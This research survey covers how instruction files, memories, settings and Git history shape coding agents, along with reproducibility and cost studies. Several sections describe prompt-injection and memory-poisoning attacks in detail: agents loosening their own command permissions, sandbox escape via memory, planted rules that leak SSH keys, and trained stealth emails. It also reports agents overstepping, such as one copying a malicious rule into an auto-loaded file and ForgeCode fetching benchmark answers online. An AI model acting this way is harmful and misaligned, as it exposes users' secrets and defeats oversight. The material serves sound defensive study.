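In Codex and Gemini CLI, the settings also determine which shell commands the agent may run. An agent that edits them can therefore loosen its own restrictions as well as choose part of its future context.

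An attack on the settings doesn't always need permissive mode. In the Cline demonstration, the model printed suspicious text from a bug report, and Cline treated it as a tool request. The user had let Cline read and edit files but not run commands. Cline wrote a rules file with an instruction not to review pull requests from certain accounts. It also overwrote its own settings to approve commands and MCP tools automatically. A later bug report could then have made Cline run commands without asking the user.

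A sandbox may not prevent this kind of escalation either. In a demonstration with Gemini CLI, a user checked the obvious instruction files in a stranger's project and then started the agent in a sandbox. The attacker had hidden another GEMINI.md deep in a build folder, with an instruction to save a memory for all the user's projects. Gemini CLI's built-in memory tool wrote the text to the user's home folder, outside the sandbox, where it would load in every later session, even after the user deleted the project.

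Claude Code's approval step also has a gap, because another agent on the same machine can edit Claude Code's files. Li and colleagues describe a maintainer who uses Claude Code for reviews while Aider runs in the background and acts on specially marked comments in the source code. A malicious commit message entered Claude Code's context at launch and led Aider to change the rules on what Claude Code may execute.

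### Rules that are already in the files

Gadgil and colleagues tested what happens once a malicious rule is in a file. They did not study how the rule gets there, but a user might, for example, copy a CLAUDE.md from a public collection without noticing one bad line.

The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, containing a small programming project and some notes on personal finances. In it, they ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They gave the agent an ordinary task and counted how often it carried out the planted rule.

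| Goal | Planted rule | Where the rule was | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | Add code to new Python files that reads and prints the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, loaded automatically | Write a search algorithm |
| Unsafe installation | Install an old version of a package with known security flaws | Notes on preferred tools, loaded if the agent reads them | Write a search algorithm |
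| Advertising | Recommend a particular credit card in answers about money | General behaviour rules, loaded if the agent reads them | Advise on everyday spending |

Each figure below is the share of ten trials in which the agent followed the rule:

| Agent and model | Credential theft | Unsafe installation | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
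| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never added the code that printed the key, but both usually installed the flawed package. Installing a package looks like ordinary setup. In the one trial where Opus refused, it recognised the version number as one with known flaws.

GPT-5.2 scored zero for the installation because it left that step to the user, not because it resisted the attack. It treated the rule as legitimate. It also moved the rule from the notes into AGENTS.md, where it would load automatically in every session, although the attacker hadn't instructed it to do so.

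Because each goal had its own file, we can't tell from the results whether the goal or the file caused the difference. Opus may have refused to print the key because the rule was obviously harmful, and the installation rule might have produced a different result in CLAUDE.md. For this reason, Gadgil and colleagues warn against comparing the goals.

They then ran three sessions in a row on the same files. The first and third sessions had tasks that could trigger the rule, and the second had an unrelated task. The cells below give the success rate in the first session, the success rate in the third, and the share of trials in which the rule was still in the files at the end.

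| Agent and model | Credential theft | Unsafe installation | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100%; rule remained in 100% | 80%, 10%; rule remained in 100% | 10%, 0%; rule remained in 60% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%; rule remained in 100% | 70%, 90%; rule remained in 100% | 0%, 0%; rule remained in 90% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0%; rule remained in 0% | 0%, 0%; rule remained in 100% | 40%, 20%; rule remained in 50% |
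| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0%; rule remained in 20% | 80%, 10%; rule remained in 100% | 100%, 90%; rule remained in 100% |

The opening session repeats the earlier test, but Haiku's rate for credential theft fell from 80 percent to 60, and Opus's rate for the installation fell from 90 percent to 70. With ten trials per cell, differences of that size can easily be due to chance.

Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise in Haiku's credential theft to code the model had already written. In the final session, the agent found the harmful lines in an existing file and treated them as normal for the project. The installation rate fell for Haiku and GPT-5.5 because the package was already there, so the attack had already succeeded.

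Opus refused to follow the credential rule every time but never removed it. It also recognised the advertising rule as a probable injection, partly because another file called for neutrality about brands, but left it in place in nine of ten trials. In the example Gadgil and colleagues print, Opus pointed out the suspicious lines and offered to delete them, even though the workspace's instructions were to update files without asking. The next session started with a fixed prompt, so nobody accepted the offer, though a real user might have.

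A rule that one model refuses can still do harm later, for example if the user runs low on their usage allowance and switches to a cheaper model. Haiku often followed the credential rule that Opus refused. The Codex models usually deleted that rule and wrote a security rule in its place. This protects later sessions better than only refusing the rule, but an agent that deletes instructions it distrusts could also delete one that the user wrote.

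In a further experiment, the opening and closing sessions tested two different rules. The agents followed them in 18.3 percent of tests with Opus, 22.5 percent with GPT-5.2, 41.7 percent with GPT-5.5 and 52.5 percent with Haiku. Although Opus had the lowest rate, both rules remained in its files in 93.3 percent of trials, the highest share of the four models. The share for GPT-5.2 was 23.3 percent.

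Opus installed the flawed package in 70 percent of trials when the package rule came first, but never when it came after the credential rule. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that rejecting one attack may make a model more likely to reject the next. But Opus still installed the package in 70 percent of trials after rejecting the advertising rule. When the package rule followed the credential rule, the credential rule was still in Opus's automatically loaded file, and such a blatant attack there may have made Opus more likely to reject the other instructions too.

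### Outside text that gets into memory

In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues also gave agents malicious outside content to get them to overwrite their own files. These attempts did not readily succeed, and the researchers suggest that agents treat such files as more privileged than other text. Two other studies found that outside content often gets into memory.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid an instruction in a quiz question and had a user ask the agent to answer the question. Each instruction was to remember an extra step for a common office task. One was to invite an outside address whenever the agent creates a calendar event, and the other three leaked emails, shared documents or form entries. The researchers combined 30 quiz questions with the four instructions and presented each combination as plain text, a PDF and an image, for 360 samples.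 They ran OpenClaw and Claude Code with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the Claude Code results don't apply to Anthropic's models.

| Agent | Model | Rule entered memory | Rule leaked data in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.4% | 82.5% |
| Claude Code | Qwen3-Max | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | 75.8% |
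| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3-Max | 68.1% | 30.8% |

On average, the rule entered memory in 66.9 percent of attempts with Claude Code and 73.7 percent with OpenClaw. It worked in a new session in 81.7 percent of attempts with Claude Code and 55.5 percent with OpenClaw. In four rows, the rule leaked data more often than it entered memory, so the later sessions must have started with the rule already stored. Multiplying the two averages for each agent suggests that the whole attack succeeds roughly 55 percent of the time with Claude Code and 41 percent with OpenClaw.

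Plain text entered memory most often, in 91.4 percent of attempts with Claude Code and 99.4 percent with OpenClaw. Images did so least often, in 47.5 and 54.5 percent respectively, and PDFs fell in between. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes directly into the task, while the agent has to open a PDF or an image with a tool and may treat the result as less trustworthy. If so, the plain-text attack resembles a user pasting in a stranger's words, which then have the same role as the user's own.

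In Claude Code, that effect was stronger when the hidden text sounded like the user asking for a favour. The rule then entered memory in 83.0 percent of attempts, compared with 48.1 percent when the text was an impersonal statement. In OpenClaw, the wording made almost no difference.

The stored rules also persisted through ordinary use. After five harmless quiz sessions, the calendar rule still worked in 93.3 percent of trials with Claude Code, down from 96.7 percent. Other rules weakened more. OpenClaw's email rule, for example, worked in 10.0 percent of trials, down from 36.7 percent. A warning placed before and after the user's request kept most rules in PDFs and images out of memory, but barely affected calendar rules already stored.

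Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic attack, in which the attacker sends a single email to a stranger's agent and can't see its response or try again. An attack counts as successful only if the agent stores a false memory, its visible reply doesn't reveal this, and the memory changes its behaviour in a later session.

They trained a language model to write such emails by testing drafts on an imitation agent. Another model scored the results, and the reward was:

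R = R_memory × (R_stealth + λ)

R_memory measures how well the false memory was stored, and R_stealth measures how little the agent's reply revealed. The small constant λ gives some credit to drafts that get into memory but are easy to notice, so training can still improve them. By default, R_memory is a fifth as large if a later session would have to search for the text instead of loading it automatically. An attacker can therefore train drafts to reach the memory that the harness loads automatically.

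The trained model's emails succeeded in 87.5 percent of 56 test cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4 percent against an agent built on Claude Code's software kit with Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues also tried seven existing methods, five with handwritten templates and two with automatic search, and none worked as reliably.

The choice of test cases probably raised these figures. The researchers started with 200 false memories, inserted each one directly into the memory of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 rather than by email, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. The success rates therefore apply to false memories that already worked on one of the agents in the test.

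### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies measured different steps of the loop and used different kinds of text.

| Study | Where the text started | Where it had to go | How the researchers wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues, early attempts | Outside content | The agent's trusted files | Exploratory attempts |
| Huang and colleagues | A quiz that the user gave the agent | The agent's memory | By hand, in the user's voice |
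| Zhang and colleagues | An email from a stranger | The agent's stored state, preferably a file that loads every time | With a model trained for the purpose |
| Li and colleagues | Any source with a lower role or narrower scope | A source with a higher role or wider scope | From a template with a harmless request |

Where the agent is asked to write probably explains part of the difference. A memory store exists to collect new facts, so adding a note is normal behaviour. Overwriting a file of standing rules is a larger step, and a model may check a request to do it more carefully.

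Effort probably matters at least as much. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are recent models from the same companies whose models Gadgil and colleagues tested, and trained emails still worked on them. Zhang and colleagues found handwritten attacks much less reliable, which fits the failure of Gadgil and colleagues' early attempts. Effort doesn't explain Huang and colleagues' results, since they wrote their text by hand, but they used other models and placed some of the text directly in the user's task.

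Permissions are a weaker explanation. The workspace used by Gadgil and colleagues contained an instruction to save anything useful without asking, so if they made their early attempts there, the agent had broad permission to write. Permissions matter more in the tests by Li and colleagues, where ten harnesses could change their own settings in permissive mode.

The results are therefore compatible. Casual attempts to rewrite an agent's rules often fail, while carefully prepared text can enter a memory store that the agent routinely updates. No study has yet tried the same attack on both kinds of file with the same model, so it is unclear how much protection the choice of file provides.

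### Programs that write to memory directly

An attacker can also get text into memory without persuading the model to save it. In a demonstration by Cisco, a user asked Claude Code to set up a project and agreed when it offered to install the packages the project needed. An install script in one package then overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. In the user's global settings, the script also added a hook that ran before every prompt and put its output into the context. To keep the attack working, the script made Claude Code turn automatic memory back on at every launch, even if the user had switched it off.

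The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested put the first 200 lines of these memory files into the system prompt. The researchers, Idan Habler and Amy Chang, began with a harmless instruction to start each reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code complied every time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key. The agent recommended putting it directly in the project's code, advised against safer methods and gave no warning.

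After Cisco reported the attack, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In Li and colleagues' terms, the fix lowered the memory's role but left its scope unchanged, and a script could still write to the files. Anthropic considers the user's account on the machine fully trusted, including any script that runs under it, and considers users responsible for checking the packages they install.

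In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Habler describes how one poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to helper agents. The demonstration in Cisco's own account covers spread between projects and sessions on one machine. Bad advice could reach colleagues through the code the agent writes, but that would depend on what they accept into the project.

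Malicious skills can reach memory in a similar way. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some harnesses, a skill the user has approved once can keep reading and writing files without asking again. The paper also lists changes to memory files and settings among the ways a malicious skill can outlast the session in which someone used it.

The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from two public collections in February 2026 for its ToxicSkills study. It found security flaws in 1,467 skills (36.8 percent) and critical ones in 534 (13.4 percent). Many of these flaws were careless mistakes, such as a password left in the text, although the report's headline describes all 1,467 skills as malicious. Human reviewers confirmed malicious instructions in 76 skills (about 1.9 percent), eight of which were still available when Snyk published the report.

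Snyk advises users to check OpenClaw's SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for changes they didn't make, but it doesn't count the skills that altered these files. Snyk separately reports that from 27 to 29 January, attackers used 335 skills to deliver a program that steals passwords and other secrets, and that they targeted the same two files. It isn't clear from the report whether the program changed the files or only copied them. Gadgil and colleagues cite Snyk's ToxicSkills as evidence that malicious skills poisoned both files, a stronger claim than Snyk's figures support.

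## Effects on cost, behaviour and test results when nobody attacks

Inherited text can change an agent's work even when everyone who wrote it meant well. Suppose two colleagues use the same model and harness on the same project, and both type "fix the failing date test". One has written a personal instruction file telling the agent to test thoroughly. The other has a month of saved memories, works on a different Git branch and last updated the harness in spring. The model receives different text from each, so one agent may run every test in the project while the other changes a line and stops.

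The colleagues could also get different results by chance. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on measuring whether an agent's rules and skills help, describes each attempt at a task as a random draw, because the model samples its output and may take a different path through the project. The paper cites repeated trials of one coding benchmark, in which the result of a single run reliably tracked the agent's overall score for fewer than one task in five. To find out what an instruction file does, an experimenter has to run many tasks with and without it and keep everything else the same.

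Keeping everything else the same is hard. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, counted 185 settings keys in Claude Code's documentation in October 2026. If each setting could only be on or off, there would be 2¹⁸⁵ possible set-ups, not counting differences in instruction files, memories or the facts a harness collects about the machine and the project's Git history.

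Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave one model 169 coding tasks under two configurations of the same harness. One sent the whole conversation in order. The other shortened older tool results as the context filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent fully solved 43 tasks with the first and 72 with the second. Lewis concludes that a test of a coding agent measures the model and harness together. The context window was very small, at 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which probably enlarged the gap. The experiment also did not vary the inherited files.

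### Updates that change the set-up

A harness can also change between runs. For example, Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md, so an update could make it load a file that had been in the project for months.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model. According to Baltes and Treude's summary, the tokens used per task rose roughly 70 percent, from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000, but the agent solved no more tasks. Ben Sghaier observes that people who notice an agent getting worse after an update usually blame the model. The study also counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five harnesses, so colleagues who install the same harness a few days apart may have different versions.

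Anthropic had a public case of this in spring 2026, after a month of complaints that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
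| A new system prompt line limited the length of the model's messages | 16 April | 20 April |

The new line set a limit of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any harm. When the company later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

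Claude Code announced the change in reasoning effort in a dialog, so an attentive user could have known about it, but the new line was in the system prompt, which the terminal doesn't display. A researcher who tested "Claude Code with Opus 4.6" throughout March and April would have tested several set-ups under one name.

### Pass rates with and without an instruction file

Developers write instruction files partly to help agents solve more tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, using four pairs of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

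They needed projects whose developers had already written such a file. SWE-bench, the usual source of test tasks, has none, so they collected 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects. Each agent tried every task three times: with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file it had generated using its own set-up command. They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with and without a generated file. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed all the tests for that task.

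| Tasks | Comparison | Average change in success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated file against none | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| The 138 new tasks | Generated file against none | −2% | 0.37 |
| The 138 new tasks | Developers' file against none | +2.4% | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these comparisons comes close to that. But the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), which is a reason to be wary of the set-up commands.

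In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran fewer tasks but repeated each one three times. The experiment used 15 tasks for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 17 for Codex with GPT-5.5, all from three Python projects, and produced 288 runs with a valid result. Khatri compared using no context file, including the full AGENTS.md in every request, and providing a set of topic pages that the agent could choose to open.

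| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Topic pages on demand | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Khatri also estimated how large a hidden difference could be. The method resamples the tasks thousands of times to get a 95 percent confidence interval [L, U] for the difference between two conditions. If the whole interval lies within a chosen margin δ, so that

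−δ < L and U < δ,

then the data are compatible only with effects smaller than δ. The intervals fitted within 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

Those bounds are less reassuring than they look because most tasks contribute a difference of exactly zero, which keeps the interval narrow. On these tasks, an agent either passed every time or failed every time, whatever text it had. Resampling also can't make up for kinds of task that were never in the sample. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57 percent of the time. Detecting a ten-point effect with the customary 80 percent reliability would take about 120 to 200 tasks, and extra repeats of the same few tasks help much less. Khatri therefore calls the bounds descriptive.

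Gloaguen and colleagues tested enough tasks to make a large effect unlikely, but they could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points. Other researchers have reported benefits. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which reviews this work, cites one evaluation in which rules files helped agents succeed.

To see why the files made so little difference, Khatri looked at attempts that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built a whole optimisation step for a compiler but introduced a bug. In another, the agent retried a request after a login token had expired, but the task required refreshing the token before it expired. Khatri judged that none of these agents lacked a fact that the project's AGENTS.md could have supplied. Khatri reran two of the near misses under all three conditions, and adding the file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

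The files in Khatri's experiment were general guides to style and structure. A file containing something the agent can't work out from the code, such as an undocumented requirement of a company's server, might do better, but neither experiment tested that.

### What the agent does differently

The agents in these experiments did read and follow the files. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the tool calls in each agent's records. When an instruction file mentioned uv, a program for installing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Some of this gap may reflect which projects use which tools, but agents rarely chose any of these tools on their own.

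With an instruction file in the context, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 used 20 percent more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, which may mean that the extra instructions made the tasks harder. Many of the instruction files included an overview of the project, but agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without them. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it ran commands to find the instruction files and then read them, sometimes repeatedly, although their text was already in its context.

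An instruction can also save work. One of Khatri's projects, a compiler called opshin, has an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the topic pages. The average run took 2,689 seconds without the file, 2,066 with it and 2,032 with the topic pages.

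The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, and the comparison of test runs covers only four tasks, one of which showed no reduction. The agent can't have completed all those test runs, because 3.67 runs of 20 minutes would take 73 minutes and the average session lasted 45 minutes. It must have stopped some early or run them in a shorter form. Codex took about the same time under all three conditions.

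The context a harness loads automatically matters because agents seldom look for guidance themselves. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a study of open-source projects with a policy on AI contributions, in which agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave an agent a memory store with four notes relevant to its task, plus tools and instructions for using it, but the agent never consulted it in 114 turns. In another run, the harness loaded an index of three of the notes into the context at launch, and the agent's first three tool calls fetched those notes. Saha ran each condition only once, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

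The content of an instruction seems to matter more than its arrangement. McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the structure of instruction files over 1,650 Claude Code sessions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports that, in that study, file length, the order of contents and conflicting instructions each had no statistically significant effect on how well agents complied. The same paper cites an experiment in which rules picked at random improved performance about as much as rules chosen by people. This result is compatible with the figures for uv, because an agent can follow a rule exactly without solving any more tasks.

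Pass rates also don't measure much of what developers want from these files. If a team's file tells the agent to use uv and the agent does, the instruction has worked, even though the hidden tests would have passed either way. The team may also have wanted the extra testing.

### The cost of following instructions

Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and by 23 percent on their own tasks, and both increases were statistically significant. The developers' files raised it by about 19 percent, with large differences between models:

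| Agent and model | No file | Developers' file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.30 | +13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.54 | +42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.19 | +6% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | +15% |

(The paper describes 19 percent as the largest increase, but its own cost figures make it the average of the four.)

GPT-5.2 shows both the size of the effect and how uncertain it is. The cost per task was $0.38 ± $0.11 without a file and $0.54 ± $0.23 with the developers' file. Treating the ± figures as margins of error, the 138 tasks together cost:

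Without a file: 138 × $0.38 = $52.44 (between about $37 and $68)

With the file: 138 × $0.54 = $74.52 (between about $43 and $106)

The difference is $22.08, but the ranges overlap widely. If the two averages were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be √(0.11² + 0.23²), or about $0.25 per task, more than the $0.16 difference. They aren't independent because both come from the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. Still, one can't be sure from these figures alone that the file made GPT-5.2 more expensive. The stronger evidence is that the average cost rose for every model, with both kinds of file and on both sets of tasks.

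Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They took 124 small changes that developers had made to 10 projects and had Codex, with the model GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate each one with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds (28.64 percent) and the median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (16.58 percent). The median for all tokens rose by 1.29 percent, because most tokens are input. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 of the tasks to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

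Khatri tries to reconcile the two papers by noting that a task can be easy for one agent and hard for another, and says that Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude models while Lulla and colleagues tested Codex. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with two models, and its costs went up. In Khatri's own Codex runs, the number of tool calls stayed the same and time and output hardly changed.

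The choice of tasks and files could explain more. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines and instruction files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose. An instruction file can add work, such as extra tests, and remove work, such as searching for the right command. Which effect is larger probably depends on the file and the task. If so, no single percentage describes what an AGENTS.md costs, and a team would have to measure the cost of its own file.

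A team that measures only once may get the wrong answer. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) added a twelve-line file to one project and gave GitHub's Copilot command-line agent two tasks. In a single run of the harder task, the agent was 44 percent slower and 41 percent more expensive with the file. Griffiths then ran each condition five times, and the medians favoured the file on both tasks, by 9 to 10 percent on the harder one and by 27 percent in time on the other. In two of the five runs of the harder task without the file, the agent wasted time re-exploring the project or building a production version that nobody had asked for. Five runs is still a small number, and Griffiths published the results through the foundation that looks after the AGENTS.md standard.

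In these experiments, instruction files had little effect on the average share of tasks an agent solved. But they clearly changed which tools it used and how much it tested, and they often raised or lowered the cost.

### A commit message that changed the bill

In April 2026, inherited text affected some customers' bills without changing the agent's work. Claude Code subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for a certain amount of use, and Anthropic can charge for extra use. The subscription doesn't cover use through other companies' harnesses, so Anthropic checked for them.

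A commit message containing the string "HERMES.md" entered Claude Code's system prompt through one customer's recent Git history. A check apparently took the string as a sign that the requests came from Hermes Agent. Anthropic then charged the customer $200.98 for extra usage, although the requests came from Claude Code.

Anthropic attributed the problem to a bug in its "3rd party harness detection" combined with the way Claude Code pulls Git status into the system prompt. By that account, two copies of a project with identical files could have produced different bills for the same prompt if only one had the string in a recent commit message. If Claude Code was loading only the last five commit messages, the problem would have disappeared after five more commits, making it harder to trace.

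Anthropic's support service at first told the customer it couldn't compensate people for "technical errors that result in incorrect billing routing". After the case attracted attention, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on the forum Hacker News as trq_, wrote that everyone affected would get a full refund plus usage credits worth a month's subscription. Thariq said the support system had not been set up to pass such a bug to the engineers.

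Other people in the discussion asked why Anthropic had switched customers to a different form of billing instead of refusing the requests. A refusal would have revealed the mistake immediately. The case also gives researchers a reason to record token counts as well as dollar costs. The string changed the price of the requests, so a comparison in dollars would have made the agent look more expensive for doing the same work.

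### Isolated runs and what to record

An isolated run leaves out personal, project and stored text unless the experimenter names it. Experimenters use isolated runs so that they know the starting conditions, and operators can also use them for security. Khatri started Claude Code with the `--bare` option, removed AGENTS.md from the project folder, and then supplied the text under test directly. Lulla and colleagues created a fresh container (a sealed-off working environment) for each project and reset the project after every task.

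Git history needs separate treatment because a test task normally comes from a bug that someone has already fixed, and the agent can look up the fix if the later commits are still in the folder. Khatri deleted those commits, removed the links to the online copy of the project and blocked access to GitHub. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the entire commit history from their 138 tasks. Removing the entire history also removes recent commit messages from the context of any harness that loads them, so the experimenter should report doing it.

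The experiments suggest a short list of what to fix and publish:

| Item | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harness version | Updates change the system prompt, the defaults and which files load | Ben Sghaier tested named releases in order |
| Hashes of the prompt and loaded files | A reader can check that a repeat used the same text | *Build-and-Find* stores hashes with each run |
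| Memory at the start | Notes from one run can affect the next | Saha checked and archived it at launch |
| Git history | It can contain the answer, and some harnesses load part of it | Khatri deleted later commits |
| Date and number of runs | Providers change their services, and single runs mislead | Griffiths repeated each condition five times |

*Build-and-Find* (2026), a test of how well agents build and then navigate a codebase, records the model, the time, and hashes of the prompt, specification and environment for every run. It still advises treating any later rerun as new evidence, because the provider may have changed the model or the harness since. Saha's checks caught a mistake in one trial run at launch, and Saha excluded that run.

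Hashing the files on disk doesn't fully record what the model receives, because a harness may cut a long file, strip its comments or load another file halfway through the task. The best record is the full text of each request, which an agent's own log may not contain. Saha found that Claude Code's log included text that hooks added at the start of a session, but not text that they added when the user sent a prompt or before a tool ran. Saha had to get the missing text from the memory program's own log.

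Isolation also has drawbacks. Khatri put the text of AGENTS.md into Claude Code's system prompt, which gave it more authority than it has in the usual user message. An isolated run is also weak evidence of how an agent behaves in a developer's everyday set-up, which includes a personal file and months of memories. Researchers studying ordinary use need to add those sources back one at a time and report each one.

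### What papers and benchmarks report

Few published experiments give enough information for anyone to repeat them. Baltes and Treude examined 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers of 2025 and 2026:

| Information in the paper | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Version of every model | 238 (73%) |
| Enough about the user's configuration to set it up again | 103 (32%) |
| Record of the agent's steps for every attempt | 31 (10%) |
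| Input and output tokens, separately | 28 (9%) |
| Exact version of every harness | 15 (5%) |
| Date of the experiments | 5 (2%) |

AI models did most of the reading for this survey and read only the papers, so some of the missing details may be in the code published with them. That can't explain the whole gap, because papers name the model far more often than the harness. Researchers are not yet in the habit of naming the software around the model, and existing guidelines don't fully correct this. For example, the proposed Harness Card checklist covers an agent's tools, control loop and environment but omits the harness version and the date.

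Baltes and Treude propose that researchers share an open-source reference harness, pin it to the same release, and extend it with separately versioned add-ons. Of the 11 harnesses they assessed, six met their requirements, including Codex, OpenClaw and Pi. Claude Code was not a candidate because it is closed-source.

Benchmark organisers have started to ask for more evidence, mainly to stop cheating. Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of agents that work in a terminal, introduced new rules in its 2026 *leaderboard integrity update*. Entrants must submit a step-by-step record of every successful attempt, and a second AI system checks these records for signs that the agent found the answer online. The organisers remove an entry if its makers gave the agent information about specific tasks.

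One of the cases that led to these rules involved an instruction file. The agent ForgeCode begins each task by writing its own AGENTS.md. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, so the answer became part of its guidance for the rest of the task. The organisers changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

The new rules don't require entrants to state the harness version or list the files it loaded. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard gives the agent, the model, the organisations behind them, the date and the accuracy, with five attempts per task. Its entries from May and June 2026 list GPT-5.5 at 83.4 percent in Codex and 78.2 percent in Terminus 2, the organisers' own harness. Readers can see that the harness made a difference of about five points, and can guess from the date which release of Codex was current. To find out what else was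 in the context, they would have to search the records of individual attempts.

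## What operators and reviewers can see

A record of an agent's steps can show that the agent ran a command but not why. The agent may have been responding to text that the harness loaded, which may not appear on the screen or in the agent's own log. To explain an odd action, a reviewer needs to know what each record leaves out.

| View of a Claude Code session | What it contains | What it leaves out |
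|---|---|---|
| The user's screen | Prompts, replies and edits, with one-line notices for much of the rest | Text that loads at launch, and text that hooks add |
| The saved transcript | Prompts, replies and whatever passes through a tool | In 2025, the system prompt and tool definitions |
| The request to the model | The text the harness sent | Who wrote it |
| What a later reviewer can recover | Records that someone switched on and nobody has deleted | By default, the full requests and most transcripts older than 30 days |

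### The screen

In its guided tour of a session, Anthropic gives illustrative token counts and marks how much of each item the terminal shows. The user asks Claude Code to fix a login bug, a request of 45 tokens. By then the harness has already loaded 7,850 tokens. Adding up the items through the end of that first task gives these totals:

| What the terminal shows | Items | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
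| Nothing | System prompt, memory, instruction files, hook output and other launch text | 8,070 | 41% |
| One line | File reads, search results, test output, two rules | 9,370 | 48% |
| The full text | The prompt, the explanation, the edits, the summary | 2,245 | 11% |

The user sees about a ninth of the text in full. In a real session, the share depends on how many files the agent reads. The one-line notices are still useful because many of them name a file the user can open.

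Later in the tour, the user asks for a helper agent to research a related problem. The helper loads its own copy of CLAUDE.md and reads 6,100 tokens of files, but returns only a 420-token result to the main session. The terminal shows a brief mention of the helper but none of what it read.

Users can run /context for more detail, but according to Anthropic's *Debug your config*, its breakdown omits CLAUDE.md files from subfolders. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, rules tied to particular files are summarized away when Claude Code shortens a long session, so a user who runs /context an hour after a strange action may not find the rule that was in the context at the time.

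### The saved transcript

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session as a plain-text file in the user's home folder. Anthropic's *Claude directory* warns that the transcript includes anything that passes through a tool, so if the agent opens a file of passwords, the transcript will contain them.

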